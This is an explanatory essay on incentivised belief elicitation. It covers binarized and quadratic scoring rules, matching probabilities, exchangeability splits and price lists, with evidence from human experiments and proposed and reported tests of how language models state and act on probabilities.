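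A fifth group started with no information about the payoffs, but after each round saw the chance of winning that each guess had earned. False reports rose from 21.7 percent in the first two rounds to 34.2 percent in the last two. Most of the false reports moved away from the center, although Danz and colleagues present the result as more evidence of a pull toward it. When the answer wasn't 50 percent, 27.5 percent of the late reports were too extreme and only 8.7 percent had moved toward the center. This may be because the feedback covered only the urn that the computer had picked. That was usually the likelier urn, and a more extreme report would have earned a better chance of winning when it was picked. Learning about the payoffs made reports less truthful in both cases, but the direction of the error seems to depend on how people learn.

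The later guesses, which required students to update on the balls they had seen, also moved toward the center. When the correct answer was neither close to one half nor extreme, students who saw the payoffs reported exactly 50 percent in 11.6 percent of cases, compared with 2.9 percent for students who knew nothing about the payoffs.

### Choosing among the payoffs directly

A subject might misreport because she doesn't see how her report affects her payoffs, or because she prefers the payoffs that go with a false report. To separate these explanations, Danz and colleagues showed 162 participants only the payoffs, without mentioning beliefs or guesses. Each participant chose one of eleven pairs of lottery tickets. One pair had a red ticket with a 36 percent chance of winning $8 and a blue ticket with a 96 percent chance. Participants knew the chance that the computer would use the red ticket,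 which was 20 or 30 percent. Otherwise it would use the blue one.

When the red ticket had a 20 percent chance of counting, the 36/96 pair gave the best overall chance of winning. But 50.6 percent of participants chose a pair with more equal chances, and 19.8 percent chose a more unequal one, so at most 30 percent chose the best pair. When the red ticket had a 30 percent chance of counting, at most 43 percent chose the best pair. These participants had no assurance that any choice was best, so some may have found the arithmetic difficult. Still, most of the errors went in the same direction as in the belief task, although participants were not asked for a belief here.

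### How the bias changes a study's conclusions

Pulling every report toward the center makes groups with different beliefs look more alike. Danz and colleagues demonstrated this by repeating Niederle and Vesterlund's 2007 experiment on gender and competition. Students added two-digit numbers, then chose between a fixed payment per correct answer and a four-person tournament that paid only the winner. Afterward they reported the probability that they had finished in each rank, from first to fourth.

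In the group that knew nothing about the payoffs of the belief question, men gave themselves a 15-percentage-point higher chance of ranking first than women who had performed equally well. This difference in confidence helped explain why more men entered the tournament. Accounting for it reduced the gender gap in entry from 26 percentage points to 15. In the group that saw the payoffs, the gap in confidence was only 4 points and not statistically significant. The gap in entry was 36 points, and 38 after accounting for confidence. A researcher with only the second group's data would conclude that confidence did not help explain the gap in entry.

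The comparison includes only 142 students. The two confidence gaps differ by 11 percentage points, but the standard errors that Danz and colleagues report for each gap imply a standard error of about 8 points for the difference. The result is consistent with the pull toward the center that they measured in the urn experiment, but it would be weak evidence by itself.

The problem may affect many studies. Danz and colleagues reviewed papers that used the binarized rule, and about 70 percent of them gave subjects some numbers about the payoffs. False reports also rose under the quadratic rule, from 25.6 to 39.2 percent, when subjects saw its payoffs. Danz and colleagues suggest asking for less precise beliefs, so that the incentives can be simpler and misreporting can cost the subject noticeably more. An experimenter could ask which outcome is most likely and pay for a correct answer. If the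 theory under test depends only on whether the subject's credence is above 30 percent, the experimenter could ask just that.

### Replications and explanations

Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa (2025), in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, reanalyzed the original data and confirmed the pull toward the center. Their result makes a mistake in the original analysis unlikely, but it doesn't show that other subjects would behave the same way. Lehmann (2025), in *Replication*, planned to test whether they would, using 140 conference participants and questions about the UK National Lottery, but obtained only eight observations.

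Ordinary risk aversion is unlikely to have caused the misreporting. It should not affect reports under this rule, and the Pittsburgh students' choices among other lotteries did not predict who misreported. Some may have wanted a reasonable chance of winning whichever urn the computer had picked, even if that lowered their overall chance. Others may not have combined the two lotteries, and the calculator's effect suggests that this matters. However, *Using Eye Tracking to Examine … Compound Lotteries* (Hajimoladarvish and Shashidhara, 2025) found that combining the stages was the most common strategy. People may be able to combine them when the lottery is the whole task, but fail when they also have to think about a report.

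Another possible explanation is noisy thinking rather than preferences. In models that Enke and Graeber discuss in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, people who find a problem hard give an answer between their own estimate and a middling default. A screen full of payoffs makes an easy question harder, which could explain why the pull toward the middle appeared only when students saw them. Crosetto, Filippin and colleagues (2020) found a similar pull even among people who understood that a distribution was uniform, and they ruled out both bad incentives and payoff hedging as causes. But a general tendency toward the middle can't fully explain the Pittsburgh results, because the students who knew nothing about the payoffs didn't show it. Being good with numbers may not help either, since the binarized rule performed poorly at every level of numeracy, according to *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief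 Elicitation Online?*, a blog summary of an online comparison.

### Two tests for a language model

In their later review, Danz and colleagues distinguish indirect tests, which look at behavior within the elicitation method, from direct tests, which look at responses to the incentives alone. These experiments all used human subjects, but a researcher could run both kinds of test on a language model.

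For the indirect test, the researcher asks about the same urn in many fresh contexts and varies only how much of the rule the prompt explains. The shortest version mentions a prize and gives no payoffs. Longer versions add a description of the random draw, then the payoff table, and finally the overall chance of winning for each report. The model can copy its first guess from the prompt, so that guess leaves little room for improvement. The guesses after one or two draws are more useful, especially for urns where the model's answers vary when the prompt gives no payoffs.

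Two controls matter more for a model than for a student. All the Pittsburgh students read that accurate guesses gave the best chance of winning. In a prompt, that statement is almost an instruction to be accurate, so the researcher should run every version with and without it. A payoff table also adds numbers to the prompt, and these could shift the answer even if their meaning has no effect. One version should also include the same table but describe it as the payoffs for somebody else's task.

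If the payoffs bring the model's reports closer to the correct answer, the rule is useful as an instruction even though nobody pays the prize. If the payoffs pull the reports toward one half and the irrelevant table does not, the model is making the same error as the students, and the researcher should leave the payoffs out. The test wouldn't show whether the model was evening out its chances of winning or repeating a human pattern from its training data.

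No change would be harder to interpret, because the model may have worked out that honesty is best or may have ignored the payoffs. To check, the researcher can switch to an improper rule that pays the prize with chance *r* if the event occurs and 1 − *r* if it doesn't. The researcher should also remove the assurance about accuracy, which would now be false. Under this rule, anyone who wants the prize and has a credence of 0.63 should report 1. A model that still reports 0.63 is not trying to maximize its stated chance of winning.

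For the direct test, the researcher shows the model the eleven pairs of tickets in random order, states the chance that the red ticket counts, and asks which pair it would take, without mentioning beliefs or forecasts. The researcher should repeat this for many different chances, and also with pairs built from another proper scoring rule, in case the model recognizes the quadratic numbers. Letting the model write out its reasoning first can also affect its choice, because the best pair often beats the next by a single percentage point, a difference that multiplication reveals but a quick answer can easily miss.

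A model that chooses well only when it can calculate has a problem with arithmetic, and adding the overall chances to the prompt should fix it. If the model calculates those chances correctly and still takes a more even pair, its choices violate the rule's assumption that every subject prefers a higher chance of winning. If a model reliably chooses the best pair but shifts its reports toward one half once it sees the payoffs, its difficulty would be in connecting a report with what the report earns. If a model reports truthfully but chooses badly among the tickets, that would suggest it reports truthfully out of habit. Its reports might be accurate, but the scoring rule would give the researcher no additional reason to trust them.

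## Matching an event to a lottery, and splitting events into equal halves

With the binarized rule, a subject has to work out how each possible report would change her chances of winning. The matching mechanism requires a simpler judgment, because she only has to find her matching probability, the known chance of winning that she considers as good as a bet on the event. With the exchangeability method, she compares bets on two parts of the same uncertain outcome, so she doesn't have to consider known chances at all.

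### How the matching mechanism works

1. The subject names a chance *m*.
2. A computer draws a number *q* between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely.
3. If *q* is below *m*, she gets a bet that wins the prize if the event occurs.
4. Otherwise, she plays a lottery that wins the same prize with chance *q*.

Suppose a student thinks there is a 60 percent chance that she finished in the top half of the room. If she names 80 percent and the computer draws 70 percent, she gets the bet on her rank, although she would have preferred the 70 percent lottery. If she names 50 percent and the computer draws 55 percent, she gets the 55 percent lottery, although she would have preferred the bet. If she names 60 percent, she gets the option she prefers whatever the computer draws.

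For a credence *p*, the overall chance of winning adds up *p* over the draws below *m* and *q* over the draws above it:

*W*(*m*) = ∫₀ᵐ *p* d*q* + ∫ₘ¹ *q* d*q* = *mp* + (1 − *m*²)/2.

The derivative of *W* with respect to *m* is *p* − *m*, which is positive when *m* is below *p* and negative when *m* is above it, so *W* is highest at *m* = *p*. Its value there is (1 + *p*²)/2, and any other *m* lowers it by (*m* − *p*)²/2. A wrong report matters only when the draw falls between *m* and *p*. This happens with probability |*m* − *p*|, and the average loss when it does is |*m* − *p*|/2.

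The same misreport costs twice as much under the binarized rule as under matching. With an $8 prize, an error of 0.1 costs an average of 8 cents under the binarized rule and 4 cents under matching. Healy shows in his course slides that the chance of winning under matching is half the binarized score, plus one half if the event occurs. The added half does not depend on the report, so it does not change which report is best.

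Matching changes which report is safe, meaning which report gives the subject the same chance of winning whether or not the event occurs. Under the binarized rule, the safe report is 0.5. Under matching, a subject who reports *m* has a chance of winning that is exactly *m* higher if the event occurs than if it does not, so the safe report is 0. A subject who wants similar chances in both cases would therefore report numbers that are too low for every event, rather than numbers that are too close to 0.5.

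Becker, DeGroot and Marschak published the underlying device in 1964 to find out what an object is worth to someone. The person names a price, the experimenter draws another at random, and the person trades at the drawn price only if it is at least as good for them as the one they named. *Incentive-Compatible Elicitation of Quantiles* (Kiefer, 2016) reports that Savage noted in 1971 that the random draw would work for probabilities too. *Explaining the BDM—or Any Random Binary Choice Elicitation Mechanism—to Subjects* (Healy, 2020) credits David Grether with the first use for beliefs, in 1981. Several economists then discovered it independently, including Edi Karni, who analyzed it formally in 2009. *Eliciting beliefs by paying in chance* (Sandroni and Shmaya, 2013) relates Karni's mechanism to a general principle for eliciting honest opinions from people whose attitude to risk is unknown.

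### Explaining it as a list of choices

Subjects often find the random draw confusing, so Healy describes the mechanism as a list of 100 questions. In each question, the subject chooses between a bet that pays $20 if the event occurs and a lottery for $20. The lottery's chance of winning rises from 1 percent in the first question to 100 percent in the last. The experimenter picks one question at random and gives the subject whatever she chose there. She will presumably choose the bet in the early questions and the lottery in the later ones, so she can save time by naming the question where she would switch.

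The list makes it easy to see why honesty is best. If the student believes 60 percent but names 80, she gets the worse option in rows 61 to 80 and the same option she would have got by naming 60 in every other row. Azrieli, Chambers and Healy proved that truthful answers are best for anyone who never prefers a package of payments that is worse in some rows and better in none. The binarized rule requires more of the subject, who must also combine its two lotteries. In Healy's comparison, everyone who meets the binarized rule's requirement also meets the list's, but not vice versa.

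Holt and Smith tested the list in 2016 on subjects who had to update a probability after seeing a signal. According to Healy's summary, reports were closest to Bayes' rule with the list, somewhat further from it when the instructions described a random draw, and furthest under the binarized quadratic rule.

Explaining the mechanism can still lead to more false reports. Sun (2022), in *Rethinking Incentive Compatibility*, told 99 online participants the chance of a red urn, from 10 to 90 percent, and asked them to report it. Half saw a full description of the mechanism as a random draw, with diagrams. The others were told only that reporting truthfully was in their interest. The group that saw the full description gave more false reports, and one participant complained of "totally convoluted directions".

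Sun attributes the false reports to misunderstanding. Informed participants who failed any of four comprehension questions gave false reports 23 percentage points more often than the uninformed group, with a standard error of 10 points. Those who passed all four differed from the uninformed group by only one point. But people who fail such questions may be careless in general, and the uninformed group included careless people too, so the comparison doesn't prove that confusion caused the errors. The direction of the errors is better evidence, because the confused participants moved their reports toward one half, whereas a wish for even chances of winning would have lowered all of them.

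Healy and Kagel looked for deliberate misreporting by having pairs of students agree on a report over a chat window. About 60 pairs used the list and about 60 used the binarized rule. Two coders flagged two pairs under the list and twelve under the binarized rule, but ten of those twelve had only tried out numbers in the payoff calculator. Accuracy on easy questions did not clearly favor either method. When 12 of 20 marbles were red, 91.7 percent of individual answers were correct with the list, 96.6 percent with the binarized rule and 92.1 percent with no payoff details. For a fair coin, the figures were 91.5, 84.8 and 93.7 percent. In a later online study, 92 percent of people passed a comprehension test with the list, 86 percent with the binarized rule and 98 percent with no payoff details. Healy suspects that payoff details distract people from easy questions and help them focus on hard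 ones.

Karni also proposed a clock version. The lottery's chance of winning rises steadily while the subject and a robot wait, and the robot drops out at a random point. The subject should drop out once the lottery is as good as the bet. If the robot drops out first, she gets the bet, and the experimenter learns only that her matching probability is higher than that point. *Belief elicitation in the presence of naïve respondents* (Hao and Houser, 2012) found that the clock was more accurate than naming a number when enough participants were naive. Part of the advantage arose because the robot sometimes dropped out before a participant could give a naive answer.

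### When the matching probability is not the credence

Even a subject who understands the mechanism perfectly reveals only how good she considers the bet compared with lotteries. Her matching probability equals her credence if she ranks bets purely by how likely she thinks she is to win, but many people don't rank bets that way. In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg described people who would rather bet on an urn with equal numbers of red and black balls than on one with an unknown mix, whichever color wins. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) stresses that such attitudes differ widely from person to person, so an experimenter can't adjust everyone's answers by the same amount.

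Suppose a subject's matching probability is 0.52 for rain tomorrow and 0.32 for no rain. These sum to 0.84, although her credences for the two must sum to 1. If her dislike of unknown chances lowers both numbers by the same amount, that amount is half the shortfall, or 0.08, and her credence in rain is 0.60. In general,

*p* = [1 + *m*(rain) − *m*(no rain)]/2.

This correction is too simple for people who also respond weakly to differences in likelihood when chances are unknown. They treat unlikely events as a bit too likely and likely events as not likely enough. A straight line can describe both distortions:

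*m*(*E*) = *a* + *s* · *p*(*E*),

where *s* is below 1 for a subject who responds weakly. An event and its complement provide only two matching probabilities, which are not enough to find *a*, *s* and *p*. The economist Aurélien Baillon and coauthors solved this by using three events, exactly one of which will occur, and also asking about each pair of them.

Take a football match that can end in a home win, a draw or an away win. The three credences sum to 1, so the average matching probability for single results is *a* + *s*/3. For pairs of results, it is *a* + 2*s*/3. Three times the difference between these averages is therefore *s*, and the credence is

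*p*(*E*) = 1/2 + [*m*(*E*) − *m*(not *E*)]/(2*s*).

| Result | Matching probability | Matching probability of the other two results together | Simple correction | Correction with *s* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home win | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Draw | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Away win | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.26 | 0.20 |

The averages in this invented example are about 0.307 and 0.573, so *s* is 0.8. The fuller correction gives credences that sum to 1, compared with 1.10 for the simple one. The fuller correction still assumes that the line is straight and that the same line applies to all three results. The same line may not apply to all three if the person is a fan of the home team, for instance because she enjoys betting on her own side.

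Random payment can also hide an aversion to ambiguity, meaning unknown chances. Suppose the experimenter uses one list for red and another for black, and a coin toss decides which list counts. A subject who bets on red in one list and on black in the other has a 50% chance of winning, whatever the urn contains. If she notices this, she has no reason to avoid the bets, and her two matching probabilities may sum to 1 even though she dislikes ambiguity. Healy warns that the mechanism isn't reliable for ambiguity-averse subjects who view the experiment as a whole.

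### Splitting a range of temperatures

The experimenter can also fix the lottery's chance and vary the event. Kiefer describes a mechanism that does this for an unknown quantity, such as a temperature. If the chance is fixed at 50 percent, for example, an expert does best by naming her median, the value she thinks the temperature is equally likely to be above or below. But she still compares a bet on the temperature with a lottery whose chances she knows, so her attitude to ambiguity can affect her answer.

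The exchangeability method replaces the lottery with a second bet, on the rest of the range. The subject chooses between winning a prize if tomorrow's high is below a cutoff temperature and winning the same prize if it is at or above the cutoff. The experimenter adjusts the cutoff until she has no preference between the bets. The two events are then exchangeable for her, and the experimenter treats them as equally likely.

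Suppose she is sure that the high will be between 10 and 30 °C. Three splits divide the range into quarters:

| Bets she finds equally good | Credence in each |
|---|---|
| Below 19° / 19° or above | 1/2 |
| Below 16° / from 16° to just under 19° | 1/4 |
| From 19° to just under 22° / 22° or above | 1/4 |

In the last two rows, she wins nothing if the temperature falls outside both ranges. Further splits would produce eighths and then sixteenths.

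The subject may dislike unknown chances, but both of her bets have them, so this dislike doesn't bias the method as long as she feels the same way about all bets on tomorrow's temperature. *Partial Law Invariance and Risk Measures* (Shen, Van Oosten and Wang, 2024) discusses a theory by Baillon and others in which attitudes to uncertainty can differ between sources of uncertainty. On that theory, comparing two temperature ranges is safer than comparing a temperature range with a lottery or an election. The method also needs an outcome that the experimenter can divide into ranges. It can show that a subject puts a 25 percent chance on 22° or above, but it can't measure her credence in a single yes-or-no event, such as a bill passing, without a second source of uncertainty to compare it with.

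### How errors spread through the splits

The later splits depend on the earlier ones. Suppose the subject's credence is spread evenly within each quarter of the range, but she mistakenly puts the first split at 20° instead of 19°. Her credence in the lower part is then about 0.58. If she makes no further mistakes, she splits that part at 16.5° and the upper part at about 23.3°. The one-degree error has moved all three boundaries, but the experimenter still treats each of the four ranges as holding a quarter of her credence.

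Goldfayn-Frank, Kieren and Trautmann, in *A Choice-Based Approach to the Measurement of Inflation Expectations*, used chained splits in UK and US surveys. Respondents gave a lowest and a highest plausible inflation rate, then said whether inflation was more likely to fall below or above the midpoint. Further questions kept splitting the chosen half until they located the median, and the same procedure then located the quartiles.

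Respondents have most trouble near the point of indifference, where they may answer at random. In one of the survey's worked examples, a random choice in the third step moves the median from 12.5 percent to either 11.25 or 13.75 percent. An "equally likely" option would prevent these random choices, but respondents could use it to avoid thinking. Goldfayn-Frank and colleagues suggest using more steps for the median than for the quartiles, because an error in the median affects every estimate that follows.

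The US respondents took about two minutes on average. Their answers implied average inflation rates that correlated at 0.75 with their own point forecasts, compared with 0.21 for a group that assigned percentages to fixed ranges. Their implied distributions were also about half as wide as that group's. We can't tell from the surveys which width was closer to what people believed.

Chaining can also reward dishonesty when the experimenter pays for a randomly chosen answer. Suppose the experimenter searches in five steps, starting with 20°, for the median of the subject whose median is 19°. If she always picks the likelier side, her average chance of winning is 61 percent, because the later questions offer bets close to fifty-fifty. If she picks the wrong side at 20° and is honest afterward, her average chance rises to 67 percent, because all the later questions concern temperatures above 20°,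 where "below" is an easy choice.

The experimenter can prevent this, and stop errors from spreading, by fixing all the questions in advance so that no answer affects which question comes next. Subjects would choose between "below" and "at or above" for every whole degree from 11 to 29, in random order, and also make a set of choices between smaller ranges. The experimenter would then find the distribution that best fits all the answers. This method takes many more questions, and some will be too easy to reveal much.

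### Giving both tasks to a language model

No published study seems to have used either method on a language model. The closest is *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026), which gave models 16 prompts about each of 500 cases in three domains, including patients who might have kidney disease. Some prompts asked for a probability, and others offered a bet at stated odds. A bet at 2 to 1, for example, is worth taking when the credence is above one third. For the most capable models, a single number per case predicted most of the answers. Weaker models often used different numerical scales in different framings, so their choices at given odds did not reliably predict their reported probabilities.

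Bets at stated odds also bring back the problem of risk aversion. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) includes choices between a sure 100 and a larger reward paid only if an event occurs. If the reward is 250, a chooser who cares only about the average payoff should take the bet when her credence in the event is above 0.40, while a chooser with square-root utility would need a credence above 0.63. Replacing the sure 100 with a lottery for the same prize removes this difference, since both options then pay 250 or nothing.

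There is some evidence that models respond to ambiguity. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) offered small open models a choice between a known 50/50 gamble and an urn with unknown chances. Most of them chose the known gamble nearly every time, far more often than people typically do. This doesn't show that their aversion to ambiguity is strong, because a model that considers the two equally likely to win could make the same choice every time from a very slight preference, or from a memory of how people answer Ellsberg's question. Matching would measure the size of the preference by lowering the known chance until the model switches to the urn. Ambiguity aversion is almost absent if the model switches at 49 percent and large if it switches only at 35 percent.

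A matching test for a model could work as follows.

1. Put a single choice in each fresh context. One option wins a prize if the event occurs, and the other is a lottery for the same prize.
2. Describe the lottery in words, for example: "A computer draws a whole number from 1 to 100, and you win if it is 35 or lower."
3. Vary the lottery's chance from 5 to 95 percent in steps of 5, in random order.
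4. Show the bet first in half of the runs and the lottery first in the other half, and swap their labels equally often.
5. Plot how often the model takes the bet against the lottery's chance. The matching probability is the point where this frequency crosses one half.
6. Repeat the test for the complement of the event, or for three events and their pairs.

With 20 runs in each order, this takes 760 runs per event. The separate contexts remove the problem with random payment, because the model never sees two bets it could combine. But they don't show whether the model would switch only once if it saw the whole list. Alternating the order cancels a mild preference for the first option, but if the model always takes the first option, every frequency will be one half, whatever it believes about the event.

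Token probabilities can reduce the number of runs needed if the model answers without reasoning first. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) used them to measure how likely a model was to choose each of several diaper brands as the price changed. It also collected the likelihoods the model stated when asked. Stated likelihoods would be a poor substitute in matching, which uses choices to avoid relying on numbers the model writes.

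The event and its complement should appear in separate prompts, because a model that sees both could make its matching probabilities sum to one, which would hide any ambiguity attitude. In *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints* (2025), a Gemma model that saw a dice event and its complement together, and reasoned before answering, almost always gave probabilities that summed to one.

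With separate prompts, a sum below 1 may have nothing to do with ambiguity. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models about stock returns in separate sessions and found that their probabilities were often inconsistent. In one case, a model that had not been offered a bet gave 0.4000 and 0.3833 for two neighboring ranges, but 0.8167 for the two combined. A researcher should therefore also ask for plain probabilities in separate contexts, and attribute to ambiguity attitude only the part of the shortfall that appears in the choices but not in those probabilities.

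A model that reasons before choosing may write down an estimate of 60 percent and compare it with the lottery's probability. Its matching probability will then agree with its reported belief, but only because it compared two numbers. Replacing the prize with a loss of the same size is a useful check. A model that takes the bet over a 40 percent lottery when it could win $8 should take the lottery when it could lose $8. If it makes the same choice both times, it is not choosing by the consequences in the prompt.

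The exchangeability test needs the same precautions about order and labels. The researcher asks about each temperature many times, in fresh contexts, before deciding where to split. Repetition averages out the random choices near indifference that are a problem in surveys, and the model can't steer later questions because the earlier ones aren't in its context. A consistent bias would still carry over from one split to the next, so the researcher should compare the results with those from a fixed set of questions. Asking again in Fahrenheit would show whether the splits merely fall on round numbers. For a benchmark, the researcher could borrow a task from Goldfayn-Frank and colleagues, whose laboratory subjects saw 20 numbers drawn from a set of 100. The researcher would show the model such a sample and then have it bet on which range another draw will fall in.

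Using both methods on the same temperature would help separate a model's credence from its attitude to unknown chances. Suppose the model splits the range at 19°, but its matching probabilities for a high below 19° and a high of 19° or more are both only 0.42. If its credence in each is 0.50, the matching probabilities sum to 0.84 instead of 1 because of how the model compares bets on the weather with lotteries. A researcher who used matching alone would have underestimated its credence in both.

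## Price lists for beliefs, and where models switch

A price list is a table of paired choices in which one option improves row by row. Healy's list for beliefs has 100 rows. A researcher who wants to present each row to a model dozens of times may prefer a shorter list.

### Nine rows for one event

Suppose a student thinks there is a 63% chance that she finished in the top half of the room. In each row of the price list, she chooses between a bet that pays $8 if she did and a lottery for the same $8.

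| Row | Lottery's chance of winning | Her choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | Bet |
| 2 | 20% | Bet |
| 3 | 30% | Bet |
| 4 | 40% | Bet |
| 5 | 50% | Bet |
| 6 | 60% | Bet |
| 7 | 70% | Lottery |
| 8 | 80% | Lottery |
| 9 | 90% | Lottery |

Her switch point is row 7. She prefers the bet to a 60 percent lottery but prefers a 70 percent lottery to the bet, so her matching probability lies between 0.60 and 0.70. If she is indifferent to ambiguity, her credence lies in that range too. An experimenter who needs a single number can use the midpoint, 0.65, which is off by at most five percentage points. The list is less informative at its ends, since someone who takes the lottery in all nine rows might have a credence of 0.09 or 0.001.

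Coarse rows distort the average of a large group very little. If rows are ten points wide and a treatment raises everyone's credence by four points, about 40 percent of the subjects cross into the next interval. Their midpoints rise by ten points, so the group average rises by about four. For a single subject, the same change is measured as either zero or ten points. Row width therefore matters more for a language model, which is a single subject.

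Holt and Smith (2016), in *Belief Elicitation with a Synchronized Lottery Choice Menu*, got more precise answers without a long table. Subjects filled in a list with steps of ten percentage points, then used a menu at the row where they switched to choose the exact chance at which they would take the lottery. If the random draw for payment landed on that row, a second draw picked one of the ten chances within it.

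An experimenter could also save time by raising the lottery's chance step by step and stopping when the subject takes it. *Incentive Compatible Active Learning* (Echenique and Prasad, 2019) shows that paying for one randomly chosen question from those asked then rewards dishonesty, as it does with chained splits, because a subject who holds out adds better offers to the draw. If our student stops honestly at 70 percent, her average chance of winning is 64 percent. If she keeps betting until the lottery reaches 90 percent, it is 66 percent. Echenique and Prasad studied lists of sure payments, and found that basing payment only on the final decision can remove the reward for dishonesty in a quick search.

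### When people switch more than once

A consistent chooser switches from the bet to the lottery once. A subject who takes the lottery at 40 percent, goes back to the bet at 50 and 60, and takes the lottery again from 70 has no single switch point, so the experimenter can't infer a credence from her choices without further assumptions.

Most of the evidence on such multiple switching comes from lists that measure risk attitudes. Yu, Zhang and Zuo (2021), in *Multiple Switching and Data Quality in the Multiple Price List*, say that a substantial proportion of subjects do it. The rate depends heavily on how the experimenter presents the task. When Bruner (2007), in *Multiple Switching Behavior in Multiple Price Lists*, read subjects a script stressing that only one decision would determine their earnings, multiple switching fell from 13.3 to 2.3 percent in one format and from 25.8 to 6.7 percent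 in another. In *Multiple switching behavior in different display formats of multiple price lists* (2019), a visual display also greatly reduced it.

These results suggest that many people who switch back and forth have misunderstood the task, but Brown and Healy's *Separated Decisions* gives a reason to think that some understood it. Subjects made twenty choices between an even chance of $10 or $5 and a riskier gamble for $15. One group knew that only row 14 would determine their payment, and another knew that a randomly chosen row would. When the rows appeared as one list, the two groups chose differently in row 14, so random payment had distorted the answers. When each row appeared on its own screen, in random order, the difference was no longer detectable (*p* = 0.697).

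Separate screens also produced more multiple switching. Brown and Healy argue that these inconsistencies must reflect the subjects' actual preferences, since the separated format gave them no reason to misreport. On this view, the more consistent answers in the list format are less trustworthy. The evidence is inconclusive because it rests on finding a significant difference in one format and an insignificant one in the other, which is weaker than directly testing whether the formats differ. Healy still recommends the single list, since asking each row separately is usually impractical with people.

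Many experimenters avoid the problem by allowing only one switch. This makes every list usable, but researchers can no longer use repeated switching to spot subjects who weren't paying attention. It is also still unclear what the switch point measures. In *A Non-Parametric Test of Risk Aversion*, Goeree and García-Pola (2023) gave 72 subjects a standard risk list with one switch allowed. Of these subjects, 69 percent made at least five safe choices, which researchers usually take as a sign of risk aversion. In a second task that tested directly for concave utility, only 30 percent of choices were consistent with it, and the number of safe choices on the list did not predict which choices these were.

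Careless answers also pull the credence estimated from a price list toward the middle row. Suppose a subject's credence is 0.85 and she should therefore take the bet in eight rows. If she answers a tenth of the rows by tossing a coin, she takes the bet in 7.65 rows on average, and counting her bets gives an estimate of about 0.82. With a credence of 0.15, the estimate would be about 0.19. Forcing a single switch doesn't remove this bias, because a subject who clicks on a random row also ends up in the middle on average. A pull toward one half on a price list may therefore come from carelessness rather than a wish to play safe.

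### The quadratic rule as an endless price list

A price list and a quadratic score look like different methods, but the score adds up the results of a list with infinitely many rows. To see this, write *τ* for the lottery's chance in a given row. A subject who takes the bet gives up a chance *τ* of the prize, and gets nothing for it if the event does not occur. A subject who takes the lottery gives up the 1 − *τ* by which the bet would have been better if the event does occur. The elementary threshold loss, ℓ*τ*, records these two mistakes:

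- *τ* if she takes the bet and the event does not occur,
- 1 − *τ* if she takes the lottery and the event occurs,
- 0 otherwise.

If her credence is *p*, she expects to lose (1 − *p*)*τ* from the bet and *p*(1 − *τ*) from the lottery. The bet is better when *p* is above *τ*, so her choice in each row indicates whether her credence is above that row's *τ*.

Now let a report of *p* fill in the whole list, with the bet wherever *τ* is at most *p* and the lottery everywhere else. Let *y* be 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. If it occurs, the mistakes are in the rows above *p*, and the total loss is

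∫ₚ¹ (1 − *τ*) d*τ* = (1 − *p*)²/2.

If it does not occur, the mistakes are in the rows below *p*, and the total is

∫₀ᵖ *τ* d*τ* = *p*²/2.

Doubling either total gives the squared error, so

(*p* − *y*)² = 2 ∫₀¹ ℓ*τ*(**1**{*p* ≥ *τ*}, *y*) d*τ*,

where **1**{*p* ≥ *τ*} is 1 for the bet and 0 for the lottery. Nine rows already come close. If the student finished in the top half, her three lottery choices cost 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Multiplying the sum by the spacing of the rows, 0.1, and doubling it gives 0.12. The squared error of her midpoint, 0.65, is 0.1225.

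The quadratic rule gives every threshold the same weight, and other proper rules weight them differently. Healy shows that an experimenter who draws some rows for payment more often than others has in effect chosen another proper scoring rule. The logarithmic rule gives the threshold *τ* a weight of 1/[*τ*(1 − *τ*)], which grows without limit near 0 and 1 and so produces the rule's infinite penalties. An experimenter can also use the weights to strengthen the incentive where it is weakest, in the rows where subjects are likely to switch and are nearly indifferent. Healy mentions drawing those rows more often, though this is harder to explain to subjects.

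The representation also gives a test of consistency. If someone's report and choices are based on the same credence, the number she reports should lie between the values in the two rows where she switches.

### Nine decisions and one report

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran this test on models, using induced beliefs, in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Each prompt contained a table of past cases with a yes-or-no outcome and zero, one, three or five yes-or-no features, and the model had to judge a new case. The chance of a positive outcome depended only on how many features were present. For each possible number, the table held 50 past cases whose share of positives exactly matched that chance. The team built tables for 49 target probabilities, from 2 to 98 percent, and shuffled the rows of each table five ways.

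One prompt asked for the probability, stated the quadratic rule, and added that reporting the true subjective probability would earn the highest expected score. Nine other prompts, each in its own conversation, asked whether to label the new case positive, given a cost for a false positive and a cost for a false negative. The positive label is worth choosing only when the probability is above a threshold, which is the false-positive cost divided by the sum of the two costs. For example, a false-positive cost of 7 and a false-negative cost of 3 give a threshold of 0.7. The thresholds ranged from 0.1 to 0.9. These decisions use a cost table instead of a lottery, but they cover the same nine thresholds as the student's list.

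The next table gives the percentage of nine-decision lists that were consistent with a single switch. The reasoning setting controls how much a model may write before it answers.

| Model and reasoning setting | No features | One | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, medium | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, high | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 100 | 100 | 100 | 95.5 |
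| GPT-5.5, none | 85.3 | 82.0 | 90.2 | 84.1 |
| Llama 4, thinking | 100 | 93.9 | 87.8 | 56.3 |
| Qwen 3.6, none | 71.4 | 58.8 | 45.3 | 44.5 |

Even the lowest of these rates is far above the roughly 2 percent of orderly lists that nine coin tosses would produce. A sensible but noisy chooser would also switch more than once in some lists. Suppose a model picks the positive label 70 percent of the time at the threshold just below its credence and 30 percent of the time at the one just above. It will get both wrong, and so switch back and forth, in 9 percent of lists. Noise of this kind could explain much of GPT-5.5's multiple switching when it answers without reasoning. Qwen's lists must contain mistakes at thresholds further from its credence, or its choice probabilities must change much more gradually from one threshold to the next.

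Sun and colleagues compared the revealed belief with the reported one for each list that had a single switch. The two agreed closely for the three models at the top of the table and less well for Llama and Qwen. GPT-5.5's revealed beliefs matched its reports better with reasoning than without, even on the easiest tables. The comparison makes the weaker models look better than they are, because it leaves out the lists that had no clear switch point. It also can't detect a mismatch within a ten-point interval.

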